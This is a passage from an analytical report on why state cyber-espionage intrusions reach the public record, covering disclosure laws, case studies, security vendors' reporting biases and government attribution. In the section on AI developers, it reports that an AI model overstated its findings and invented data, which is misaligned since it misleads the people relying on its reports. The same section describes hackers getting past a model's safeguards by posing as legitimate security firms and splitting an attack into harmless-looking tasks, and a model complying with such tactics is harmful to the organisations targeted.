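| US CIRCIA | Final rule under review | Probably, if the loss is substantial | Probably, if the loss is substantial | A federal agency |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 | Only if it endangers a product's security | Seldom | Authorities, and affected users |
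| California SB 53 | In force | No | Only if death or injury results | A state agency |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No | Probably only if harm follows | A state office |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In force for companies that signed | Not named | Yes | The EU's AI Office |

When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed its rule on cybersecurity incidents in 2022, Renee Jones, one of its directors, said that companies might not be reporting some material incidents at all, according to Cooley's *SEC Votes To Propose New Rules For Cybersecurity Disclosure And Incident Reporting* (2022). An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Since December 2023, the SEC has required public companies to file a notice under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that an incident is material,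 rather than of discovering it. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The notice must give the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company, but it may omit technical details that would hamper the response.

Whether a theft of source code is material depends on the company. A start-up with one product would struggle to argue that the theft was immaterial, while a conglomerate might conclude that losing one code repository makes no difference to its shareholders. Foreign companies listed in the United States have a similar disclosure duty on a different form, as SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) explains. Private companies, including most start-ups, have no such duty.

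A company can postpone public notice of an intrusion if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 days, and by up to 60 more in extraordinary cases involving national security. Theft by a foreign intelligence service is an obvious candidate for delay, so the exception applies disproportionately to state intrusions.

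Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies do not have to report under it until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a final rule. The agency missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 and later targets of May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The proposed rule would require covered companies to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) gives the agency's estimate that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, including many in information technology.

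Under the test described in National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a substantial loss of confidentiality would be enough to trigger a report, so a large theft of code should qualify even if every system kept running. The reports would go to CISA and are exempt under the act from freedom-of-information requests. CISA could subpoena companies that did not comply, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). It would publish only anonymous summaries, which could help researchers estimate the number of missing cases but would not let them identify victims.

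Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report any product flaw that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and they must also inform affected users. Theft of source code must be reported only if it could weaken the product, for example because the files list unrepaired flaws or include the keys that sign updates. Theft of plans for next year's product would not have to be reported, and theft of the weights of a model that runs only on its developer's own servers usually would not either.

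California's SB 53, one of three sets of rules that apply specifically to AI developers, has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their exfiltration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy agency copies a model and only studies it, the developer therefore doesn't have to report the theft under this law. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

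New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in 2025 required them to report the theft of model weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 moved the text closer to California's, so a theft without further consequences will probably not have to be reported. The reports will go to a state office.

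The EU code of practice is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models promise to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including exfiltration of its weights, within five days of learning of it. Of the six sets of rules, only this code expressly covers the theft of weights whether or not it injures anyone or matters to investors. Reports under the code are not public either.

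### Six cases

The following cases show how companies have behaved with and without a duty to disclose intrusions. The dates come from the companies' statements and filings, except those for Cloud Hopper and OpenAI, which come from investigators and journalists.

| Case | Victim learned of it | Public learned of it | Source of the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora (Google) | Mid-December 2009 | 12 January 2010 | Google's blog |
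| Cloud Hopper | Late 2016 or earlier, depending on the victim | Campaign in April 2017, most known victims' names in December 2018 and June 2019 | Investigators, then Reuters |
| OpenAI | Early 2023 | 4 July 2024 | *New York Times* |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | 12 December 2023 | 24 January 2024 | SEC filing |
| Microsoft | 12 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | SEC filing and blog |
| F5 | 9 August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | SEC filing after an approved delay |

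In January 2010 Google announced that intruders in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the email of Chinese human-rights activists. It said the same operation, which researchers named Aurora, had hit at least 20 other large companies. Adobe, Rackspace and Juniper Networks acknowledged attacks of their own, but most of the others never did. If Google's minimum is right, at most about a fifth of the victims came forward. The bank Morgan Stanley became known as a victim only in 2011, after activists stole and published the emails of a security contractor, HBGary. Google had an unusual reason to disclose the intrusion, because it used the announcement to explain why it might leave the Chinese market.

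Cloud Hopper was a Chinese campaign against managed service providers, companies that run other companies' computer systems. By breaking into one provider, the intruders could reach many of its clients. The consultancy PwC and the defence company BAE Systems described the campaign in April 2017 without naming the providers. In December 2018, when American prosecutors charged two of the alleged hackers, Reuters named HPE and IBM as victims. In June 2019 Reuters named six more providers, including Fujitsu and Tata Consultancy Services, and clients such as the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson. It also reported that some providers, fearing liability and bad publicity, had withheld information from clients whose systems the intruders had entered, so those clients could not disclose the intrusions themselves.

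OpenAI's response to a 2023 breach shows how a private company could decide against disclosure before the newer rules. Early that year, someone got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to the *New York Times*. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but they decided against a public announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. This may therefore not have been a state intrusion, but the public learned of it more than a year later and had to rely on the company's account of who was responsible. The company's reason for not announcing the breach would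 also have applied if a state had taken the same files.

Microsoft and HPE filed notices within weeks of the SEC rule taking effect. Both blamed the Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard for reading the email of some of their staff. Each filing said that the incident had not had a material impact on operations, so the companies most likely filed out of caution about an untested rule. Microsoft's first notice mentioned email accounts and some attached documents. In March 2024, the company added that the intruders had used information from the emails to reach some of its source code. A researcher who recorded the case in January and never updated the entry would have classed it as a theft of email.

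HPE's notice also disclosed an earlier intrusion, which the company had learned of in June 2023. The intruders had copied a limited number of files from its document-sharing system, and HPE had concluded at the time that the theft was not material. The public heard of it only because HPE thought the two intrusions were probably related.

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of appliances that manage and protect traffic to large organisations' websites. In August 2025 it discovered that a state-backed intruder had been in its development systems for a long time and had downloaded some of the BIG-IP source code, along with information on flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. On 12 September the Justice Department determined that a delay in public disclosure was warranted. F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it, and released fixes that CISA ordered federal agencies to install. The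 delay gave F5 time to prepare the fixes, but its customers did not know for those two months that a foreign government might have a list of weaknesses in their equipment.

### Whether the newer rules have changed the record

The filings by Microsoft, HPE and F5 suggest that the SEC rule has had some effect on what companies disclose. The two intrusions at HPE in particular might otherwise have stayed private, since the company considered neither material. But before the rule existed, Google disclosed Aurora within a month and Microsoft published accounts of state intrusions. Six prominent cases cannot show how many companies would not have disclosed their intrusions without the rule.

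A count of SEC filings would also not show whether companies have become more open about intrusions. A company that once wrote only a blog post may now file a Form 8-K as well, which raises the count even though the company has disclosed no additional intrusion. Companies have also changed which part of the form they use. In May 2024 an SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents and to report others under a general heading, Item 8.01. A count of Item 1.05 notices alone would have fallen afterwards even if companies had been just as open as before.

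The SEC's disclosure rule has probably changed the timing of disclosures more than their detail. In their notices, companies often report that an unauthorised party gained access and that the investigation continues, but they rarely explain how the intruder got in. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology companies Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast for misleading investors about how the SolarWinds operation had affected them. According to the SEC, Mimecast had not disclosed what kind of code the intruders took, and Unisys had described the risk of an intrusion as hypothetical when it knew of two. All four cases concerned statements made before the new rule. In November 2025, under new leadership, the SEC dropped its lawsuit against SolarWinds.

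The SEC's disclosure rule gives extortionists another way to push victims to disclose attacks, which probably raises the share of criminal cases in the public record. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had failed to disclose the gang's attack.

A company can most easily keep a theft secret when nobody outside it needs to know. If a government steals unreleased designs, research notes or source code from a private American company, and the company's own staff find the intruder, customers have nothing to patch and the company has no loss of personal data to report to U.S. states. The same is largely true of model weights, unless the developer has signed the EU code, in which case it reports the theft only to the AI Office. A theft like the one from F5 is much harder to hide, because thousands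 of customers must install patches and will ask why. The public record of source code theft therefore probably overrepresents thefts of code that runs on customers' machines and underrepresents thefts that only give a competitor a head start.

The SEC rule is also the one of the six most at risk of being repealed or weakened. In April 2026 five American financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it considerably (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, wants to reduce what companies must disclose, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what appears to be a line-by-line review of the disclosure rules. If the SEC removed the item, companies could still report to CISA, California or the EU, but none of the remaining rules would require them to tell the general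 public that a foreign government had stolen their code.

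## Commercial motives behind threat reports

Even if a victim stays silent, a security vendor may describe the intrusion in a threat report, usually without naming the victim. Vendors write most of the detailed public accounts of state espionage. They also sell security products, and that business shapes which intrusions they find and which they publish.

### From a client's network to a public report

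Vendors learn of many intrusions through paying customers. They install probes and filtering devices in their clients' networks, which gives each vendor a view that others lack, as Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues explain in *A different cup of TI?* (2020). Suppose a vendor's software flags a strange program at one client. Analysts identify the internet address the program contacts and search for it in every other client's records. If it turns up at three more, the vendor has found a campaign. Northmere, the invented payroll company, is not a client, so the search would miss it even if the same intruders were reading its files.

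The vendor then writes up the case for its subscribers, who also receive feeds of indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that software can search for. The leading vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. They vet subscribers, partly to keep intruders from checking whether they have been detected.

Most vendors publish only a small fraction of their threat reports, for marketing, and leave out the indicators that subscribers receive. They may not publish some cases at all, because a client's contract forbids it or the police have asked them not to. Campaigns with many victims are probably easier to write about than a theft from one company, since readers might recognise a lone victim even if the vendor withheld its name.

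A public report advertises the vendor's skill. Buyers find it hard to measure how well a security product works, so a vendor shows them its staff's ability by analyzing a dramatic intrusion, according to Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay in *A tale of two cybers*. They quote Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the Russian vendor Kaspersky, who described the aim as a "PR-coup" that attracts subscribers and earns the industry's respect. Vendors also want to impress investors and the market analysts who review their products.

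### What a vendor sees and what it publishes

A vendor's public reports can be skewed because it sees a skewed set of intrusions, or because it sees a representative sample and publishes selectively. The two cases can look the same to outsiders.

| Illustration | Large companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions that occurred | 100 | 100 |
| Vendor A: sees | 40 | 10 |
| Vendor A: publishes | 4 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
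| Vendor B: sees | 20 | 20 |
| Vendor B: publishes | 4 (20%) | 1 (5%) |

Each vendor publishes five reports, four of them about large companies. A researcher with access to vendor B's private files would find equal numbers of large and small victims and could correct the error. Vendor A's private files would not help, because 80 percent of the intrusions in them also hit large companies. Correcting the error there would require more small customers or another source of evidence.

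### Seven hundred threat reports

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay tested for selective reporting using 700 public threat reports from 2009 to 2018. Commercial vendors wrote 629 of them and independent research centres wrote the other 71. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that Deibert directs, is the best known of these centres.

One study used public statements, earlier research and an interview with a researcher at a prominent vendor to identify what makes a case more likely to appear in a public report. The interviewee said the case had to involve "something unique", such as a zero-day (a flaw exploited before the software's maker has a fix). A notorious attacker or a prominent victim also helps, especially a victim from an industry that buys expensive security.

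To test this, the researchers looked at attacks on civil society, meaning activists, journalists and non-profit organisations. State hackers often target them, but few of these groups can pay for a vendor's services. The researchers coded whether each report discussed an attack on civil society, how much attention it gave the attack, the victims' countries, and any government blamed.

Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13 percent) discussed a threat to civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. Apart from three operations in Egypt, the reports contained almost nothing about such attacks in Africa or South America. The independent centres published about a ninth as many reports but recorded twelve operations in five African countries and six in Latin America. Only eight commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and two of those mentioned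 civil society. Citizen Lab had traced spyware used against civil society in 22 countries.

These totals alone cannot prove bias, because state hackers might attack companies and governments more often than other targets. The case studies are more informative, since they compare what different investigators published about the same attackers.

APT28, the Russian military intelligence group that broke into the Democratic National Committee, is one example. Commercial vendors wrote 57 reports about it, of which 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. Yet Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21 percent of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns, just behind governments at 24 percent. SecureWorks, a commercial vendor, put the share at 36 percent in another campaign. A reader of the commercial reports as a whole would have thought that APT28 attacked civil society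 only occasionally.

In another case, Citizen Lab reported on a phishing campaign against Tibetan activists that it estimated had cost the operators about $1,000. No commercial vendor reported on the campaign. Six months after Citizen Lab's report, the vendor Recorded Future described a new campaign against Tibetans that it traced to the same attacker, who was by then using more sophisticated methods.

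The researchers also examined Tropic Trooper, a group with suspected links to China. None of the five commercial reports on it mentioned civil society, although one listed a web address containing the word "tibetnews" among the technical traces, and another cited Citizen Lab's earlier research on the group. At least some vendors therefore seem to have had evidence of attacks on civil society and chosen not to publish it.

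Maschmeyer and his co-authors acknowledge that their counts could have refuted their theory but cannot rule out other explanations. Independent centres are biased too, because they set out to study civil society. All three case studies start from Citizen Lab investigations, so they involve attacks on civil society that somebody had already found.

### What this means for technology companies

Vendors like to write about intrusions into large technology companies. Maschmeyer (2018) points out in *Eliminating a Blind Spot* that Operation Aurora became infamous for the theft of Google's source code, while few people know that its other main target was the Tibetan community. Reports on state intrusions probably overrepresent technology companies relative to activists.

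Technology companies can be overrepresented in vendors' reports even if most intrusions into them never become public. If vendors published 5 percent of intrusions into technology companies and 1 percent of intrusions into activist groups, to use invented figures, technology companies would be heavily overrepresented, but 95 percent of their cases would still be missing. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay counted reports, so the true percentages cannot be calculated from their data.

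Vendors probably apply the same preferences within the technology industry. A theft from Northmere by an unknown group with a stolen password lacks everything they look for in a public report, such as a famous chip designer as the victim, a known Chinese group or a zero-day. But large companies also have lawyers who can insist on silence. The study did not examine how often a client's contract blocks a report, and it is unclear which effect is stronger for the largest companies.

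### How little two leading vendors have in common

Bouwman and colleagues studied material that vendors normally show only to subscribers. One of them, an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors, analysed 7,308 of the vendors' reports and about 420,000 indicators from 2013 to 2018. The organisation cooperated on condition that the researchers not name it or the vendors, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis.

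Both vendors claimed to track 22 of the same hacking groups, often under different names. After the names were matched, an average of 2.5 percent of a group's file fingerprints appeared in both vendors' lists of indicators, as did 2.8 percent of its internet addresses and 4.0 percent of its domain names. The highest overlap for any group was 21 percent. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second did so an average of more than a month after the first, though that figure is based on a few dozen cases.

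If two vendors each independently collected a random 7 percent of a group's indicators, they would share about 0.5 percent of all the group's indicators (0.07²). Their combined list would contain about 13.5 percent, so the overlap would be 3.6 percent of the list, which is within the range that Bouwman and colleagues measured. Real vendors do not sample at random, and indicators are different from intrusions. A group that sets up a new server for every victim, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did, would produce almost no overlap even if both vendors knew its methods well. Still, the low overlap that Bouwman and colleagues measured suggests that each vendor sees only part of what a group does, and that one vendor may miss a case that is plainly visible to another.

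*Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) found significant limitations in many public and commercial threat intelligence feeds. Customers cannot easily judge what they are missing. In Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds*, Bouwman calls this a market with asymmetric information, in which sellers know more about the product than buyers do. He and his colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence and found that they cared more about saving their analysts' time than about catching every threat, and that poor coverage did not bother them much. If other customers feel the same way, vendors have only a weak commercial reason to look for the intrusions they miss.

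The private reports also provide a rough check on selective publication. Civil society was their third most common type of target, after government and finance, even though few such groups could afford a subscription. It has a much smaller place in the public reports, which suggests that vendors know of many attacks on civil society that they do not publicise. The comparison is loose because the private data come from two vendors, cover subject areas that one subscriber chose, and include international organisations in the civil society category. Technology ranked only about tenth of 16 categories in the private data, lower than its prominence in the news might suggest, although telecommunications and aerospace were counted separately.

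### The vendor's own country

Most threat-intelligence firms are based in North America. Their customers are mostly in rich Western countries, so they are more likely to see a Chinese intrusion into an American company than an American intrusion into a Chinese one. An American vendor that discovered its own government's operation would also have reasons to keep quiet, because publishing could damage the operation and the vendor may sell to that government.

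The commercial reports in *A tale of two cybers* attributed 40 campaigns against civil society to states, including 35 to China, Russia or Iran and five to Vietnam, North Korea or Lebanon. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to China, Russia or Iran and eleven to other governments, including American partners such as Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China, Russia and Iran may well be the most active states, but vendors still left out campaigns that the independent centres found.

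Kaspersky, a Russian company, is the best-known exception among vendors. Makridis, Maschmeyer and Smeets, in *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, note that it has published on Western covert operations that received little attention elsewhere. More recently, Chinese security companies have also begun to name foreign hacking groups. If the United States stole data from a Chinese phone maker, a Chinese or Russian vendor would therefore be more likely than an American one to disclose it.

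Each country's vendors probably under-report their own government's operations, so reports from several countries cover a wider range of operations than the same number from one. A researcher who reads only Western reports will find many Chinese thefts from American companies and few American thefts from Chinese ones, whatever the true numbers are. Russian and Chinese reports need the same scrutiny, because vendors there may also benefit from embarrassing a rival state.

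### What the vendors can say in their defence

Vendors have good reason not to invent intrusions, because they would lose the respect of other specialists if rivals repeatedly proved them wrong. Many publish indicators and describe the attackers' methods, so other companies can confirm or dispute the findings. Volunteers maintain APTNotes, a public collection of old reports, so anyone can check an early claim. Vendors are also often cautious about assigning blame. Only about half of the commercial reports in the 2020 study tied an operation to a particular state with reasonable confidence.

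Commercial reports also cover far more than other sources. Without them, the study would have had 71 documents instead of 700. Scholars have used them to challenge exaggerated fears, too. Jon Lindsay, one of the study's three authors, relied mainly on commercial reports for his 2013 study of the Stuxnet sabotage in Iran. He concluded that cyber warfare of that kind was generally beyond lone hackers and small groups of amateurs, contrary to a popular belief at the time.

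Some secrecy also protects victims, since intruders can learn from a public report which of their servers and tools to abandon. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay describe the vendors' failing as omission. Checks by other specialists do little to correct this, because they can test only published claims.

### Which reports the press picks up

Journalists in turn cover only some of the cases that vendors publish. This affects researchers because some datasets, such as the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, rely partly on press coverage.

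In 2014 Kaspersky exposed The Mask, a group that was probably state-backed and had spied on government agencies and energy companies since at least 2007. Kaspersky considered the campaign the most advanced of its kind, but it got little press coverage. When the company reported on Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, more than 2,000 news stories followed.

Makridis, Maschmeyer and Smeets collected vendors' reports on cyber operations and measured how much news coverage each operation received. Operations that used zero-days received significantly more coverage, while those against military or financial targets received less. Disruptive and destructive operations received more coverage than espionage, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant link between coverage and attribution to Russia, China, Iran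 or North Korea, so any preference for those countries probably enters when vendors choose what to publish. Their models explained only a limited part of the variation in coverage.

EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker* offers clearer evidence that the press prefers visible disruption. Since January 2023, attacks that flood a website with traffic have made up 30 percent of the incidents reported in the EU media it monitors, but only 15 percent of those in EuRepoC's database. European outlets also pick up many incidents that American organisations reported first, so American vendors' choices about what to publish also affect European coverage.

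A quiet theft of source code with a stolen password is therefore unlikely to appear in the news, even after a vendor has published a report on it. Someone compiling a record of intrusions from newspapers would probably miss the case, though they might find it in technical reports.

### AI developers as reporters

Companies that build AI models have begun to publish their own threat reports. A security vendor watches the victim's network, whereas an AI developer watches its users' accounts, some of which belong to intruders. The developer can therefore learn of intrusions into companies that have no security vendor, but only if the intruders use its models. It cannot see intruders who run a freely downloadable model on their own servers.

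Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group the company labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected the group in mid-September 2025 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers used Claude Code, a programming tool that can run commands by itself, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. To get past the model's safeguards, the hackers claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and broke the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks.

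Anthropic estimated from the volume and speed of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At one technology company, the operators had Claude search databases, pick out proprietary information and sort the results by intelligence value. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. A group that asked Claude for help a few times a week might have escaped notice, so this kind of reporting probably also favours conspicuous intrusions.

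Anthropic's report named no victims and published no indicators of the attack, such as domain names, file fingerprints or the tools involved. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist known as djnn says a threat report should include these details so that others can find the same attack on their own networks. Another consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an academic commentary from the University of Melbourne, also criticizes the missing details. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information, according to a copy of the news site's story in the AI Incident Database.

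Other companies had published more. In October 2025 the security company Volexity reported on a suspected Chinese group that it believed was using language models. It released indicators and explained its reasoning, based partly on the group's nonsensical decisions, which a human hacker would have been unlikely to make. OpenAI's report the same month classified the behaviour of the attackers it described under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

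In Anthropic's defence, the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, so file fingerprints would have been less distinctive than those of custom malware. One critic thought that existing defences would probably detect such tools anyway. But Anthropic could still have named the tools or listed the servers that the hackers used. The account may still be true, but without this evidence outsiders must take the company's word for the number of targets, the role of the Chinese state and the share of work that Claude did. In a post summarising the report, Anthropic at first claimed that the model had made thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and readers had no data to check either version.

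Anthropic also had commercial reasons to publish. The report shows the company's product, Claude, doing the work of skilled hackers and ends by recommending AI for defence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta competed with Anthropic and released such models, so LeCun had an interest of his own. The report also includes details that reflect badly on the product. Hackers used deception to get past Claude's safeguards, and Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work.

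One Anthropic study covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its own investigators had found them. The sample therefore leaves out anyone who evaded both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, is a set of case studies on subjects from hacking to fraud. The report also accuses rival Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). WDBO (2026) reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and quotes the company's explanation that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use.

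Malpedia, an online library of malware research, lists Anthropic's reports and attaches 37 group labels to the September 2026 one. To avoid double counting, dataset compilers will need to match these labels with the names other vendors use. The published account of GTG-1002 contains no technical traces to compare, so they cannot match that label from it.

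## Cases that governments choose to reveal

Police and intelligence agencies know of intrusions that neither companies nor vendors have made public. They learn of some by spying on the hackers and of others from victims who report in confidence. Officials decide which of these cases to make public, and when. *Contested Public Attributions of Cyber Incidents and the Role of Academia* (Egloff, October 2019) describes public attribution as having gone from "an incredibly rare event" to a regular one in five years. Part of the growth in official cases over that period therefore reflects a change in what governments publish.

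### Six ways to reveal an intrusion

| Form | What officials need first | What the public usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Indictment | Evidence they could use in court | Names of the accused, dates and methods, with many victims anonymous |
| Sanctions notice | A legal finding, which may rest on secret evidence | Names of the accused and a short account |
| Joint advisory | Agreement among several agencies, often in several countries | Methods and technical traces, seldom victims |
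| Attribution statement | Political approval | The state held responsible, often with little evidence |
| Review-board report | Cooperation from the companies involved | A detailed history of one incident |
| Declassified assessment | Consent of the agencies whose sources it could expose | The agencies' conclusions, without most of the evidence |

American prosecutors can obtain an indictment by showing a grand jury probable cause, but Justice Department policy tells them to bring charges only if they expect admissible evidence to be enough for a conviction. The evidence in *United States of America v. Yin Kecheng*, a Justice Department case against two Chinese hackers, includes bitcoin payments of about $466 for rented servers and a request for a victim's files sent from an internet address tied to one of Yin's personal accounts. A hacker who kept personal and working accounts apart would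 have left prosecutors less evidence, so indictments probably overrepresent careless intruders.

Sanctions need no trial, so they can come sooner. The Treasury Department sanctioned Yin on 17 January 2025 for breaking into its own systems between about September and December 2024. The thefts from companies in his joint indictment date from 2018 to 2020, but the Justice Department (2025) did not unseal the indictment until that March.

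Publishing a case may show the intruders how a government agency was watching them. They may then change their methods or go quiet, and the agency can no longer watch them. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, add that one country's agency may still be collecting intelligence on a group when an ally exposes it.

Prosecutors also need the victim's logs, its staff as witnesses and often its estimate of the damage. A company that fears publicity can be slow to provide these, and prosecutors can reassure it by withholding its name.

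Diplomacy affects when governments reveal intrusions. American prosecutors unsealed their first charges against Chinese army hackers in May 2014, during preparations for a summit between the two presidents. According to Egloff and Smeets, this gave the American side leverage and moved cybersecurity up the agenda. Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. A government that needed China's help that month might have delayed the charges.

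Coordinating with allies also takes time. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with equipment for breaking into its network. The Netherlands expelled them but did not tell the public until 4 October, in a joint statement with Britain. American prosecutors announced charges against Russian officers the same day.

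### What governments gain from accusing

Egloff and Smeets list six goals of public attribution. A government may want to set a norm of acceptable behaviour, to deter or compel an adversary, or to cause "friction" by forcing hackers to rebuild their tools. It may also want to prompt defenders to protect themselves, to strengthen ties with allies, or to raise the prestige of its own agencies, which compete for budgets. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein both warned China and promoted the investigators when American prosecutors charged two members of the Chinese group APT10 in 2018. He said that the United States and its allies sometimes even knew "who is at the keyboard", according to Good Morning America's *US indicts alleged Chinese hackers for 'unrelenting effort' to steal tech*.

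A government's goal affects which cases it reveals. An ordinary spying case is a poor choice for illustrating misconduct, because most states spy and international law is largely silent on espionage in peacetime. The United States has instead promoted a norm against stealing secrets for commercial benefit, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* describes the 2014 charges as part of that effort. Stealing chip designs for a Chinese competitor is a clearer violation of this norm than stealing source code to find flaws for later spying, even if the victims suffer equally.

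A government that wants to cause friction for intruders gains most by exposing expensive, previously unknown tools. Intruders who used free software and stolen passwords lose little when someone describes their methods. This goal therefore biases disclosures towards technically advanced operations, much as vendors' marketing does.

Exposure seems to disrupt hacking groups' operations. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University project on disclosures about nine hacking groups. It concluded that the disclosures had not deterred similar behaviour, but that the groups had paused their operations. The APT10 indictment contains similar evidence. In February 2007 InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and American businesses, published web domains the group was using, and the group soon dropped them. After a security company published another list in April 2017, the group switched to new domains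 and new versions of its malware. Victims who searched only for the published traces would have missed the later intrusions.

An agency might expose the intrusion methods it is worst at detecting, to push intruders towards methods it can detect more easily. Egloff and Smeets describe this as advanced counterintelligence, and it is unclear how often agencies attempt it. If they do it regularly, the methods in official advisories are unrepresentative even of those the agencies know about.

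Egloff and Dunn Cavelty's *Attribution and Knowledge Creation Assemblages in Cybersecurity Politics* (2021) examines how investigators come to believe an attribution before anyone announces it. They divide the process into recognising an incident, responding to it and attributing it publicly, and argue that people rely on assumptions about known enemies throughout. Their example is the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2014 and 2015. Officials and private companies investigating the theft built on each other's findings.

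Assumptions about who carries out intrusions can reinforce themselves. If new malware resembles a Chinese group's tools, analysts file the case under that group's name, which makes the next match easier. Malware from an unfamiliar country matches nothing and stays unattributed. Egloff and Dunn Cavelty worry that attention to familiar enemies limits what is known about other attackers, and they want universities to collect data independently. Familiar enemies may also appear more often because they are the most active, and attribution data alone cannot distinguish that explanation from bias.

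### Which cases are probably missing

Officials are least likely to reveal an intrusion they know about only through a sensitive source. If an informant inside a foreign intelligence service reports that his colleagues have copied a company's source code, a public accusation might expose him. Officials can wait until someone else publishes evidence and then confirm it. The charges in March 2025 against employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, followed a leak of the company's documents about a year earlier. The Justice Department also thanked Microsoft, Volexity, PwC and Mandiant for helping with the 2025 investigations. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a vendor and a government discovered an intrusion separately just because both describe it.

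Agencies also keep quiet about intruders they are still watching. Egloff and Smeets write that a government will probably want to gather as much intelligence as it can before going public. Suppose a government learns of 20 intrusions every year and publishes half of them six years later. At the end of 2026, it would have published ten cases for each year up to 2020 and none for any later year. A plot of the published cases would wrongly suggest that the intrusions stopped after 2020.

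Governments seldom reveal intrusions by their allies. According to Egloff and Smeets, allied governments hack into each other's networks "all the time", mostly for espionage. Canada's signals intelligence agency tracked a French espionage group, and the public learned of this work from a leaked document. Kaspersky was also following the group and published its own account. Rupp (2024) likewise observes in *Striking the Right Balance* that states typically attribute operations to their adversaries.

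Governments almost never reveal their own intrusions. According to KVIA, American officials do not deny that the United States hacks other countries, but they distinguish this from Chinese hacking, which they say serves repression abroad and possible sabotage of critical infrastructure. The public record of American intrusions into foreign technology companies comes mainly from leaked documents and foreign accusations. The inclusion probability for such cases in American official sources is close to zero, and reweighting those sources cannot restore a kind of case they do not contain. Egloff (2019) argued more generally that governments' political bias and companies' commercial incentives give people reason to doubt that public attributions are representative.

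### Three rounds of American charges

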